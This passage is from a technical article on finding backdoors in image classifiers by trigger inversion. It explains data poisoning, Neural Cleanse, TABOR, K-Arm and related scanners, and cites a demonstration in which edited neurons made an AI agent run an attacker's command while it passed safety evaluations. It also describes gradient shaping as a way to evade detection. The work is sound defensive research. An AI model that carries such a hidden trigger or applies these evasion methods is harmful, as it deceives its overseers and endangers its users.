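# Finding neural-network backdoors by gradient-based trigger inversion, and how attackers evade it

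## What a backdoored model is and what its recipient can check

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that somebody has planted and that appears only when the input carries a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its user expects. Trigger inversion looks for backdoors in a finished model by searching for a small change to the input that would act as a trigger. Finding one unusually easily counts as a sign of tampering. Much of the early work on the method dealt with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

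The best-known case involves traffic signs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and planted a backdoor in it. They then stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the sign a speed limit, with 95 per cent confidence. (They made sure that no cars were about, and took the note down afterwards.)

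The attacker here wants the model to classify stop signs bearing the sticker as speed limits, so stop signs are the source class and speed limits are the target class. Some triggers work on inputs from any class. *Neural Cleanse*, an early and influential paper on detecting backdoors by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a sticker that makes the model classify any traffic sign as a green light. The paper defines a backdoor as having a trigger that sends arbitrary inputs to one class, though it also considers triggers that work only on certain classes.

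### How poisoned data plants the behaviour

A classifier is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Given a photo, it returns one score per class, and these class scores work as probabilities that add up to one. A photo of a stop sign might get 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "warning". The model's answer is the class with the highest score.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the model's score for the labelled class. For the photograph above, that gives a loss of about 0.11 if the label is "stop" and about 2.66 if the label is "speed limit". The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. If the loss falls by 0.002 when a weight grows by 0.01, the entry for that weight is −0.2. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the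 direction that lowers the loss (upwards, in this example), and repeats this many times over the training pictures.

This procedure works the same way whether or not the labels are true, and Gu and colleagues exploited that. They pasted a sticker at the bottom of stop signs in training photographs, scaled it to each sign's size, and labelled those pictures "speed limit". Then they trained the model on the altered and unaltered pictures together. On an altered picture, the loss is low only if the model outputs "speed limit", and only the sticker distinguishes that picture from an unaltered stop sign, so gradient descent arrives at weights that respond to the sticker. This is called data poisoning, and the altered share of the data can be tiny. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on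 backdoor detection, mentions attacks that succeeded with 0.005 per cent.

The attacker has to train one set of weights both to classify signs and to detect the sticker. The attacker can't add a second network that detects the sticker and a last layer that lets it overrule the classifier, because the customer usually specifies the architecture and would notice the addition. In the traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer that were active only when the sticker was present, which looks like the result of training one network for both jobs. Since those neurons are inactive on clean pictures, the backdoor can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged.

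### Why an accuracy test misses it

A careful customer tests a new model on labelled pictures that were not used in its training. The table shows the percentages such a test would have produced for three backdoored traffic-sign models, each triggered by a different sticker, and for an honestly trained model.

| Model | Accuracy on clean signs, average over classes | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
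|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0 | 88.3 | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The last column gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Here, those inputs are all stop signs. The model backdoored with the yellow square misclassified about nine in ten stop signs that carried the sticker, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 0.7 points below that of the honest model. The customer's test pictures have no stickers, so they don't trigger the planted behaviour.

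In the middle column, accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by between 3.6 and 12 points. Someone who had the same model without the backdoor could have noticed the drop. The customer has no such model to compare, and would see a classifier that is somewhat weak on one class, as plenty of classifiers without backdoors are. Looking for skewed errors has been proposed as a way to catch backdoors, but when Wang and colleagues tried it, it consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, another traffic-sign classifier. On easier tasks there may be hardly any skew to find. Gu and colleagues also backdoored a classifier of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in a corner as the trigger, once for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09 per cent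 of the digits that carried it.

Retraining the model for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor either. In the same paper, a user downloads the American sign model and retrains its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger. When the original model had no backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent.

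Poisoning data is one of several ways to plant a backdoor. An attacker who can write to the file that holds the weights can also change them directly. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a demonstration in which altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons made an agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. The agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft has not observed attackers using the technique, and Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers had not yet appeared in the wild. Nearly all the evidence on how well detection works therefore comes from models that researchers backdoored themselves.

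### What the recipient has to work with

Wang and colleagues assume that the recipient has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean examples, and enough computing power to test and modify the network. The recipient does not know whether the model has a backdoor, or what its trigger and target class would be. The recipient may also lack the training data needed to retrain the model from scratch.

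A recipient who never receives the training data cannot use many of the existing defences. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, sorts defences partly by whether they need access to the training data, to the model's internals, or only to its outputs. Activation clustering, for example, needs the training data because it looks for poisoned examples in it, assuming that they produce different internal activity from clean ones, as *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) explains.

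A copy of the weights from before the tampering would also help the recipient a great deal. The Microsoft researchers whom Pogorelec quotes consider comparison with the original necessary to reliably detect edits like theirs. But this requires a trusted original, which does not exist if the party that first trained the model also planted the backdoor.

The recipient has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients. Training adjusts the weights while the pictures stay fixed, but the recipient can keep the weights fixed, set the label to "speed limit", and compute how the loss changes with each pixel of a stop-sign photograph. The recipient then changes the pixels in small steps that reduce the loss, until the model classifies the photograph as "speed limit". Trigger inversion uses the same method to search for a single change that works on many pictures.

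The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which the model's answer switches from one to the other. If a photograph of a stop sign fades step by step into one of a speed-limit sign, the boundary lies at the blend where the label changes. Wang and colleagues think of a backdoor as a shortcut across this boundary, because a sticker is enough to change the label of a stop sign that would normally need heavy alteration.

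Each layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. This list is a point in the layer's feature space, which has one dimension per neuron. Two photographs of the same stop sign, one taken at noon and one at dusk, differ in almost every pixel but may lie close together in the feature space of a late layer. The neurons that respond to the sticker are directions in this space, so some searches look for the backdoor in feature space instead of among the pixels.

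### Backdoors and adversarial examples

The gradient on the pixels can also be used to attack models that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input altered, often invisibly, so that such a model misclassifies it. Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from backdoors in two ways. The alteration in an adversarial example is made for one image and does nothing on others, whereas one backdoor trigger works on many images. A backdoor also requires somebody to have changed the model.

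Gu and colleagues compare their Post-it with earlier stickers that other researchers had designed to make an honest network misclassify stop signs. Those stickers had to exploit whatever weaknesses the network happened to have. A backdoor attacker instead chooses the pattern first and trains the network to respond to it, so the trigger can be something as unremarkable as a yellow square.

In practice, backdoor triggers are harder to distinguish from adversarial perturbations. Researchers have found universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make a model with no backdoor misclassify many different images, so reach is not a reliable test. Reese and colleagues concede that a patch that causes strong misclassification could be either. TrojAI's test teams trained their models to be accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples to make the two easier to tell apart, but false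 alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme. Many came from ordinary misclassification errors.

The difficulty seems to me to lie in the definition itself.

Something is a backdoor because somebody put it in the model, but the recipient can examine only the model's behaviour, not how it was made. Finding a pattern that works as a trigger therefore does not by itself prove that anyone planted it.

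### What a recovered trigger adds

A recipient without the training data has two main alternatives to trigger inversion. Weight analysis computes statistics of the model's weights and passes them to a second classifier, trained on models known to be backdoored or clean. Input filtering inspects each input while the model is in use. STRIP, for example, blends the input with other images and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes, since a trigger tends to override the rest of the image.

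Weight analysis is fast and produces a suspicion score. A scanner is any complete procedure that takes a model and returns a verdict or a score. Researchers usually grade scanners by AUC, the chance that a scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, two backdoored and two clean models form four pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and a scanner that ranks three of those pairs correctly has an AUC of 0.75. One weight-analysis method in TrojAI reached an AUC of 0.99 on a set of malware detectors and 0.75 on a set of object detectors.

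AUC measures how well a detector ranks many models, but the recipient has only one. A score of 0.8 for that model means little without a threshold, which has to come from comparable models already known to be clean or backdoored. Even then, the recipient learns only that the weights look unusual. Reese and colleagues count it among the weaknesses of weight analysis that it yields a probability and no explicit evidence of a backdoor.

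The recipient can test a recovered trigger, the pattern that the inversion search returns, by pasting it onto clean photographs that the search did not use and counting how many move to the suspected class. This gives an ASR that anyone else with the model can check. The search also gives the pattern's target class, and the recipient can use the pattern to find the neurons that respond to it. Wang and colleagues use these neurons to filter out triggered inputs and to repair the model.

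Inversion takes more computation than a trained weight classifier because it runs a fresh optimisation for each model, while the classifier needs only a single pass. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with the classifier and verifying the results with inversion. Inversion may not recover the attacker's own trigger, because it searches for the smallest change that has the same effect, which may be smaller than the planted trigger or look different from it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) therefore describes this kind of detection as two tasks, reconstructing a candidate trigger and testing whether the candidate is anomalously effective.

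## How to search for a trigger by gradient descent

Most later searches build on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as the possible target and uses gradient descent to find the smallest patch that makes the model classify clean images from the other classes as that target. In a backdoored model, the true target class should need a much smaller patch than the rest, so Neural Cleanse runs an outlier test on the patch sizes.

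### The mask, the pattern and the objective

A patch has a place and an appearance, and the search describes them with two arrays of numbers. The mask, m, holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. The pattern, Δ, holds a colour for each pixel position. To apply them to a picture x, the recipient computes, pixel by pixel,

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The pattern replaces the picture where the mask is 1, leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0, and blends with it at values in between. The same mask and pattern must work for every picture.

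The search then adjusts m and Δ to minimise

loss(candidate class, f(x')) + λ·|m|

over the recipient's clean pictures. Here f(x') is the model's output for the altered picture, and the loss is the same negative logarithm as in training, with the candidate class as the label. The size term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of all its values, and λ is the price of one unit of size. Without a price on size the search would be useless. Pasting a photograph of a speed-limit sign over the whole picture makes any decent classifier answer "speed limit", whether or not it has a backdoor.

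If the model has a backdoor, the planted trigger is one patch that sends inputs to the target class, so the smallest patch that does this can be no larger than the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues base the method on this bound and on the expectation that attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice.

The triggers this search targets overwrite pixels completely, so a mask of zeros and ones could describe them. Gradient descent can't use such a mask, because it relies on the effect of small changes in each value. A continuous mask lets it fade a pixel in or out gradually.

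For example, a pixel in a greyscale picture might have the value x = 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the search might have reached a mask value of m = 0.9 and a pattern value of Δ = 1 at that pixel. (The numbers here and in the next example are illustrative.) The altered pixel is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92. It changes at the rate Δ − x = 0.8 as m grows, and at the rate m = 0.9 as Δ grows. The recipient multiplies the model's gradient at that pixel by 0.8 to get the gradient for the mask, and by 0.9 to get the gradient for the pattern.

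Suppose the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 as the pixel brightens. It then falls at a rate of 0.4 as the mask value grows. With λ = 0.01, the size term rises at a rate of 0.01, so the total still falls, and gradient descent raises the mask value. If the loss fell at a rate of only 0.01 as the pixel brightened, it would fall at a rate of 0.008 as the mask value grew. The size term would rise faster than that, so gradient descent would lower the mask value instead. Over many steps, the mask fades wherever a larger mask value would reduce the loss by less than it increases the size term.

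Suppose two finished patches cover 16 and 80 pixels, with mask values of 1 throughout, and both have a classification loss of 0.05. At λ = 0.01, the total loss is 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21 for the smaller patch and 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85 for the larger one. Even with a classification loss of zero, the larger patch would have the higher total, because its size penalty alone is 0.80.

No single λ suits every model. If λ is too high, the search minimises its loss with an empty mask that diverts nothing, and if it is too low, the patches come out larger than they need to be. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the patch keeps diverting more than 99 per cent of the clean pictures, and they found that the exact threshold hardly affected detection. *BEAGLE* (2023), a paper on backdoor forensics, explains that λ starts small so that the pattern first reaches a high ASR, and the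 search can trim it afterwards.

### How closely the result matches the planted trigger

Wang and colleagues tried the search on six backdoored models. They made four of these by data poisoning, with a white square as the trigger. The other two are face-recognition models backdoored with an earlier method, Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to activate particular neurons, then retrains the model to link those neurons to the target class. The sizes in the table are L1 norms of the mask.

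| Model | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger | Recovered as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

The recovered triggers were all smaller than the planted ones and worked at least as well. Their attack success rates were all above 97.5 per cent, while those of the planted triggers were at least 97.0 per cent.

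The recovered patch differs from the attacker's trigger partly because the size term removes any pixel not needed to produce the model's response. The model may also never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, in which case a slightly different patch works better than the original. These effects are mild in the four poisoned models. The recovered patch sits where the attacker put the square and looks roughly like it, with a few pixels missing or off-white.

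In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered patch is in a different part of the picture from the planted one and looks nothing like it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's focus on particular neurons, which also disturbs others, so that a wide range of patches can set off the backdoor. The search finds the smallest of them. Their comparison of the neurons most important to the planted and recovered triggers supports this explanation. For each trigger, they took the top 1 per cent of neurons in the second-to-last layer, then divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The result was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the poisoned models, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan Attack models.

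### Getting a better patch out of the search

The L1 norm adds up the mask values, so eighty pixels with a mask value of 0.2 count the same as sixteen that the pattern overwrites completely. The basic search can therefore return a faint trigger spread over much of the picture when a compact patch would have worked. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from searching a clean classifier for a patch that makes it classify planes as dogs. (Such a patch in a clean model is called a natural trigger.) Many of the mask values lay between 0 and 0.1. The patch touched 725 pixels and had an ASR of 66 per cent. Its faint pixels contributed to the attack, since the ASR dropped quickly once the researchers had deleted all but about 150 pixels.

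They attribute the problem to multiplying the mask by the pattern. In the one-pixel example above, the pattern's gradient is proportional to the mask value, so at m = 0.05 the colour hardly moves. Increasing the mask value, in turn, does little to improve the objective until the colour is useful. Gradient descent can therefore stall at a local optimum, where no small step improves the objective although a much better solution exists elsewhere.

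Their method, known as Pixel, does away with the mask. Each colour value gets two adjustable numbers, one for brightening (b₁) and one for darkening (b₂), and the altered value is

x' = x + 255·s(b₁) − 255·s(b₂), with s(b) = ½(tanh b + 1),

which they cut off at the ends of the valid range from 0 to 255. The function s is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 on the left and at 1 on the right. At b₁ = −3 the pixel brightens by 0.6 of a level, and at b₁ = −4 by less than 0.1. Over that whole stretch the pixel is as good as unchanged, so gradient descent can leave it there. A single tanh for both directions would lose this advantage. "No change" would then sit at b = 0, the steepest point of the curve, where a nudge of 0.1 shifts the pixel by 25 levels. The size penalty adds up similar curves over all pixels. This approximates the L0 norm, a plain count of altered pixels, as *Backdoor Vulnerabilities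 in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes.

For planes and dogs, the new search needed 39 pixels and reached an ASR of 83 per cent. On eight pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its patches altered 32 to 61 times fewer pixels than Neural Cleanse's. The average ASR on unseen pictures rose from 42 to 62 per cent, and the search took about four minutes per pair, down from nine.

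All of those figures come from clean models, but a scanner has to separate clean models from backdoored ones. A search that finds smaller patches in both kinds of model does not necessarily widen the gap in patch size between them. Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm, a scanner that was already close to 90 per cent accurate, and its accuracy on 300 models from TrojAI rose by 2 per cent. In two of the backdoored models, the recovered trigger shrank from 616 to 351 pixels and from 381 to 86.

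Another way to improve the patch is to build more knowledge about triggers into the objective. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, collected the wrong answers that the basic search gave for two traffic-sign classifiers, one clean and one backdoored. Some patches were huge or scattered all over the picture. Some were compact but covered the sign itself, and one contained the planted trigger along with a good deal of surplus. The researchers added a penalty against each fault:

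- Against large patches, they penalise the mask values and also any colour that the pattern holds outside the mask.
- Against scattered patches, they add up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values.
- Against patches that cover the sign, they blank out the pixels under the mask and penalise the patch if the model no longer recognises the original class.
- Against surplus, they show the model the patch alone, without the picture, and penalise the patch if the model does not answer with the target class.

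For a mask of zeros and ones, the scatter penalty counts the neighbouring pairs of pixels that differ. Sixteen isolated pixels away from the edge of the picture have four such pairs each, or 64 in all. Arranged as a 4 × 4 block, the same sixteen pixels have only 16. The L1 norm is 16 for both arrangements.

Guo and colleagues start the six weights for these penalties at small values, then raise them all by a fixed factor whenever the patch diverts enough pictures and lower them by the same factor otherwise. They measured how well the recovered area matched the planted one in 20 backdoored traffic-sign models with triggers of different shapes, sizes and positions. On average, 60 per cent of the recovered area lay on the planted trigger with Neural Cleanse, and 92 per cent with TABOR. The share of the planted trigger that the search recovered rose less, from 43 to 52 per cent. The extra penalties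 are evidently better at removing what doesn't belong to the trigger than at finding the rest of it.

These penalties also depend on assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of the picture, reasoning that a trigger in the middle might cover something important. A planted trigger that covered the number on a speed-limit sign would therefore be penalized as if it were false.

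*Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) makes a weaker assumption about shape. Its method, TopoTrigger, favours masks that form a single connected piece, so it can rank masks differently from TABOR's scatter penalty. Sixteen pixels in a straight line have 34 differing pairs of neighbouring pixels, while two separate blocks of 2 × 4 pixels have 24. The scatter penalty is therefore lower for the two blocks, but TopoTrigger favours the line because it is connected. A thin scratch or pen stroke would make a good trigger, which is a reason to prefer the topological version.

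Hu and colleagues see the huge number of possible triggers as a main difficulty, so besides favouring connected shapes, they make the search produce several different candidates for the same class. If one run ends in a local optimum, another candidate may still be close to the planted trigger. These changes are all limited to patches on the image, but *UNICORN* (2023) also optimises a transformation of the input to find other kinds of trigger.

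### The cost of trying every class

In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) report that trigger inversion won nine of eleven TrojAI rounds, each with a new set of models. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Its drawback is that it takes a lot of computation.

For the YouTube Face model, which distinguishes 1,283 people, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. For the Trojan Attack models, which have 2,622 classes, they estimated that a full analysis would take up to 17 days. These searches cover only backdoors that work on pictures from every class. If the trigger might work on just one source class, the recipient has to search each pair of source and target classes separately, which for a traffic-sign model with 43 classes means 1,806 searches instead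 of 43. Wang and colleagues found a backdoor this way in a model of handwritten digits, but it had only ten classes and therefore 90 pairs to search.

Wang and colleagues saved time by stopping most of the searches early. The search finds a rough patch in its first few steps and then refines it, so the ranking of classes by patch size settles long before the patches do. In the YouTube Face model, after the first ten steps, about 80 of the 100 classes with the smallest patches stayed the same from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues therefore ended the rough search once the list had been stable for a while, which took 35 minutes. They finished the search only for the top 100 classes and for another 100 chosen at random as examples of ordinary classes, which took 44 more minutes. The total was 1.3 hours, a quarter of the original time, and the backdoored class stood out just as clearly.

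A serious weakness of this approach is that a class dropped at the rough stage is never reconsidered. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a TrojAI model with 14 classes in which the target class still had one of the larger patches after ten steps, so a scanner that kept only the best five classes discarded it.

A single search can replace the loop over classes. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) looks for the patch that makes the model's outputs for all pictures as similar to each other as possible. A working trigger has this effect whichever class it targets, so the objective doesn't need to include a target class.

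In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) avoid the loop by testing individual neurons first. They feed ordinary pictures to the model, raise the activation of one neuron at a time, and record how the class scores change. A neuron is suspicious if raising its activation lifts the score of one particular class whatever the picture shows. Clean models can also contain such neurons, because some neurons detect a strong feature of a class. The researchers therefore run a mask-and-pattern search for a patch that excites the suspicious neuron, and flag the model only if the patch consistently diverts pictures to that class.

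With the neuron as a guide, the search needs very little data. Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, and in most settings ABS detected over 90 per cent of the backdoored ones with a single picture per class. ABS relies on one neuron being enough to set off the backdoor, and on ranking that neuron near the top. In one TrojAI model that Shen and colleagues examined, the neuron that mattered ranked 134th, while the scanner was searching from the top ten.

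Shen and colleagues conclude that a scanner should not commit early to particular candidates. Their K-Arm scanner treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. The machines are the candidate classes, or pairs of source and target class, and a turn consists of finding a smaller patch than before that still diverts more than 99 per cent of the pictures. Every candidate first gets two turns. After that, the next turn usually goes to the candidate with the highest score, which combines how fast its patch has been shrinking and how small it already is. Speed matters more at first, while all patches are large. With a probability of 30 per cent, the turn goes to a random candidate instead, so that one that starts badly can recover.

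Two additions matter a great deal in practice. The first is to screen the candidates beforehand, because giving each one a first turn takes a lot of computation when there are many. Data poisoning tends to raise the target class's score on clean pictures too, so K-Arm keeps a class only if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65 per cent of them. On ImageNet, this reduced 1,000 classes to about 20. The second addition is to check the opposite direction, from target to source, because two classes that merely resemble each other tend to need small patches both ways.

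Shen and colleagues compared several scanners on 3,231 models from the first four rounds of TrojAI, leaving out backdoors that use colour filters. The times are averages per model. The K-Arm figures for rounds 2 to 4 include both additions.

| Scanner | Accuracy, round 1 | Time, round 1 | Accuracy, rounds 2–4 | Time, rounds 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 624 s | 57% on average | over 30,000 s |
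| Neural Cleanse with early selection | 71% | 508 s | 51–58% | 3,210–3,708 s |
| ABS | 67% | 543 s | 62–79% | 525–1,527 s |
| TABOR | 80% | 1,142 s | 55–60% | over 30,000 s |
| K-Arm | 90% | 276 s | 89–91% | 204–341 s |

K-Arm took 56 per cent less time than Neural Cleanse in round 1 and about 99 per cent less in the later rounds, where the models had more classes and the pairwise search was unavoidable. Much of the saving comes from the screening. Without either addition, K-Arm needed about 1,770 seconds per model in rounds 2 to 4. The check in the opposite direction slows the scanner somewhat but raises its accuracy from 75–80 per cent to about 90 per cent.

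K-Arm is also more accurate than Neural Cleanse, even though Neural Cleanse gives every class a full search. Shen and colleagues explain that a search given enough time also finds small patches for many classes without a backdoor, so the planted trigger no longer stands out. TABOR has the same problem in their tests, so its good results on traffic signs may not hold more generally.

The ranking of the scanners depends on the attack. On 14 ImageNet models, half of them with a Trojan Attack backdoor, ABS and K-Arm both classified every model correctly. ABS took about 80 minutes per model and K-Arm less than four, while Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours and classified 71 per cent correctly.

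### What the operator has to decide

Whoever runs such a search still has several settings to choose, and some of them can change the verdict.

The success of the search depends partly on the number of clean pictures. Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With all 50,000 training pictures, it detected about 67 per cent of the backdoors whose triggers covered 6 per cent of the picture. With one picture per class, it detected 20 per cent. A patch that has to divert only ten pictures to the target class can exploit peculiarities of those ten. But the recipient does not need the training data. Wang and colleagues got equally clear results with half of their test pictures, and kept the other half to check the recovered triggers. K-Arm worked with fewer than 20 pictures per class.

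The search also depends on its random starting values. Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, with a yellow rectangle as the trigger for the class "airplane". In 60 per cent of runs, Neural Cleanse returned something close to the rectangle. In the other 40 per cent it returned a shape that probably represents a wing, a real feature of aeroplanes. That shape was no smaller than the patches for other classes. If runs are independent, the probability that five of them all miss the rectangle is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. Restarts multiply the computation, and they also find smaller patches for classes without a backdoor, so every class should get the same number of restarts before patch sizes are compared.

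Step size involves a similar compromise. Zhu and colleagues point out that a large step can jump over the narrow region in which the trigger works. A small step makes the search very slow and more likely to settle in another local optimum. Most of these searches use Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales each step by the size of recent gradients, so the step size still has to be chosen, but less carefully.

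Finally, the operator needs a rule for stopping. Neural Cleanse runs until the patches no longer change or, for large models, until the ranking is stable. K-Arm stops as soon as one patch is small enough or time runs out. To see how long the search takes, Shen and colleagues followed 100 backdoored models from each of the four rounds. After two turns, the true target class had the smallest patch in only 60 to 70 per cent of them. The share rose to about 90 per cent, but the number of turns needed differed between rounds, so no fixed number would have suited all four. In the remaining roughly 10 per cent of models, the target class never had the smallest patch.

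## Why gradients lead the search to a planted trigger

Trigger inversion works only if a backdoored model has a small patch to find and the gradients of the loss lead the search to it. Wang and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a patch exists. Few researchers asked why gradient descent should be able to reach it until Zhu and colleagues took up the question in 2023.

### The shortcut inequality

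Wang and colleagues picture a classifier with three classes, A, B and C, whose inputs lie along a line. In a clean model, an input from class C has to move past class B to reach class A. A backdoor with target class A adds a second direction, which they call the trigger dimension. Inputs from B and C can reach class A with a short move in that direction, however far they are from A along the line.

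Let |T| be the size of the planted trigger and δ(i→t) the smallest change that moves all inputs of class i into the target class t. If the trigger works on every input of class i, then

δ(i→t) ≤ |T|.

This is the bound on which the basic search rests, and it holds whatever goes on inside the network. If the trigger works on every class, the same bound applies to δ(all→t), the smallest change that moves inputs from all classes into t. To detect the backdoor, the recipient needs a stronger statement:

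δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i) for every other class i.

The left half follows from the definition of a trigger, but the right half is an expectation about attackers and ordinary classes, and it can fail. If ordinary classes need patches of about 60 pixels, a planted trigger of 16 pixels stands out, but one of 80 pixels may not. If the trigger works only on stop signs, the bound applies only to stop signs, and the patch needed to divert every class may be as large as in a clean model. Wang and colleagues also assume that most classes are not targets, since an attacker who planted many backdoors would risk discovery. If every class were a target, all the patches would be small and none would be an outlier.

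### Why a small trigger can still be hard to find

If a model responded only to the exact trigger, the inequality would still hold, but gradient descent would have no slope to follow. A combination lock is similar, because its solution is short but a thief learns nothing from a combination that is nearly right.

Trying patches at random is very unlikely to find one that works, even if the backdoor also responds to patches quite different from the planted trigger. A 4 × 4 pixel colour patch has 48 numbers. Suppose the backdoor works whenever each number is in the correct half of its range. A random patch then works with probability 1 in 2⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion. Halving the accepted range for every number makes that probability another 2⁴⁸ times smaller.

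Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculate how many random candidates are enough to find a working trigger. The number is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of candidates that work. For a 95 per cent chance of success it is about 3.7/ρ, or roughly a quadrillion patches in this example. They then ask how much better a searcher can do by learning from failed attempts. This searcher knows which models are possible but not which one is real, and can submit patches and see the label each one produces.

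If the searcher learns only whether a patch produced the target class, identifying the right one of 48 possible models takes 47 queries in the worst case. Seeing which wrong class the model returned helps to varying degrees. Hwang and Seok constructed two families of 48 models in which every trigger has the same ASR and every query returns each label equally often overall. One family requires 5 queries and the other 15, because wrong answers rule out models faster in the first. The difficulty of finding a trigger therefore depends on how informative failed patches are, as well as on how many triggers work.

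A recipient with the model's weights can tell when a patch raises the target class's score, even if the label doesn't change. If the score rises from 0.01 to 0.03, for example, the loss falls from 4.6 to 3.5. The gradient also gives the loss's sensitivity to each of the patch's 48 numbers. This helps only if the loss starts to fall while the patch is still some way from the planted trigger.

### The trigger effective radius

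Zhu and colleagues measure how far a patch can deviate from the planted trigger before the backdoor stops working. They take a picture with the trigger and look for the smallest change, confined to the pixels the trigger covers, that makes the model give a different label. The average size of this change over many pictures is the trigger effective radius. They search for the change with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses a function's slope and an estimate of its curvature.

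They measured the radius for ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, using all the training and test images and two network architectures. For each attack, they also trained ten backdoored and ten clean models and ran Neural Cleanse on them. Attacks with a larger radius were generally easier to detect. Differences in radius accounted for 60 per cent of the variance in AUC between attacks (r² = 0.60).

The correlation is based on only ten attacks, and each AUC comes from only 20 models. If the attacks were a random sample of possible attacks, the usual 95 per cent interval for r² would run from about 0.08 to 0.89. The attacks also differ in more than their radius. WaNet, for example, warps the whole picture, so a search for a small patch might miss it at any radius. The definition of radius may also add to the correlation, because a trigger that covers more pixels can be disrupted in more ways, which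 tends to make the smallest disruptive change smaller.

Zhu and colleagues provided more convincing evidence by using an attack called gradient shaping to change the radius while keeping the trigger the same. Detection became worse as the radius shrank.

### Reaching the basin

A trigger's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches that trigger. It includes patches that do not yet activate the backdoor, so it can be much larger than the region the effective radius describes.

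If the basin covers 20 per cent of the starting range, one run from a random start has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If the basin covers only 1 per cent of the range, that chance falls to about 10 per cent, and the recipient needs 222 runs to reach 89 per cent.

In 48 dimensions, a box with 20 per cent of the space's volume spans about 97 per cent of the range in each dimension. A box half as wide in every dimension has less than a quadrillionth of the space's volume. Neural Cleanse nevertheless recovered the yellow rectangle from the CIFAR-10 model in 60 per cent of runs. The gradients must have led the search there from a region far larger than the set of patches that already worked.

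Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem about the simplest case, a loss that depends on a single number and whose graph consists of straight segments. Many neural networks also compute functions made of linear pieces, though in far more dimensions. The proof treats the search as a random walk between segments, where the probability of each move depends on the segments' lengths and slopes and on the step size. It then merges the segments into two groups, those inside the basin of the best solution and those outside. It assumes that a search never leaves the basin once inside, because its steps there are too short. The chance of success then increases with the width of the basin and with the chance that a step from outside lands in it.

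The formula printed in the paper can give negative probabilities, but the two-group model has a simple solution. If the basin covers a share w of the range and each step from outside enters it with probability q, the search is still outside after n steps with probability

(1 − w)(1 − q)ⁿ.

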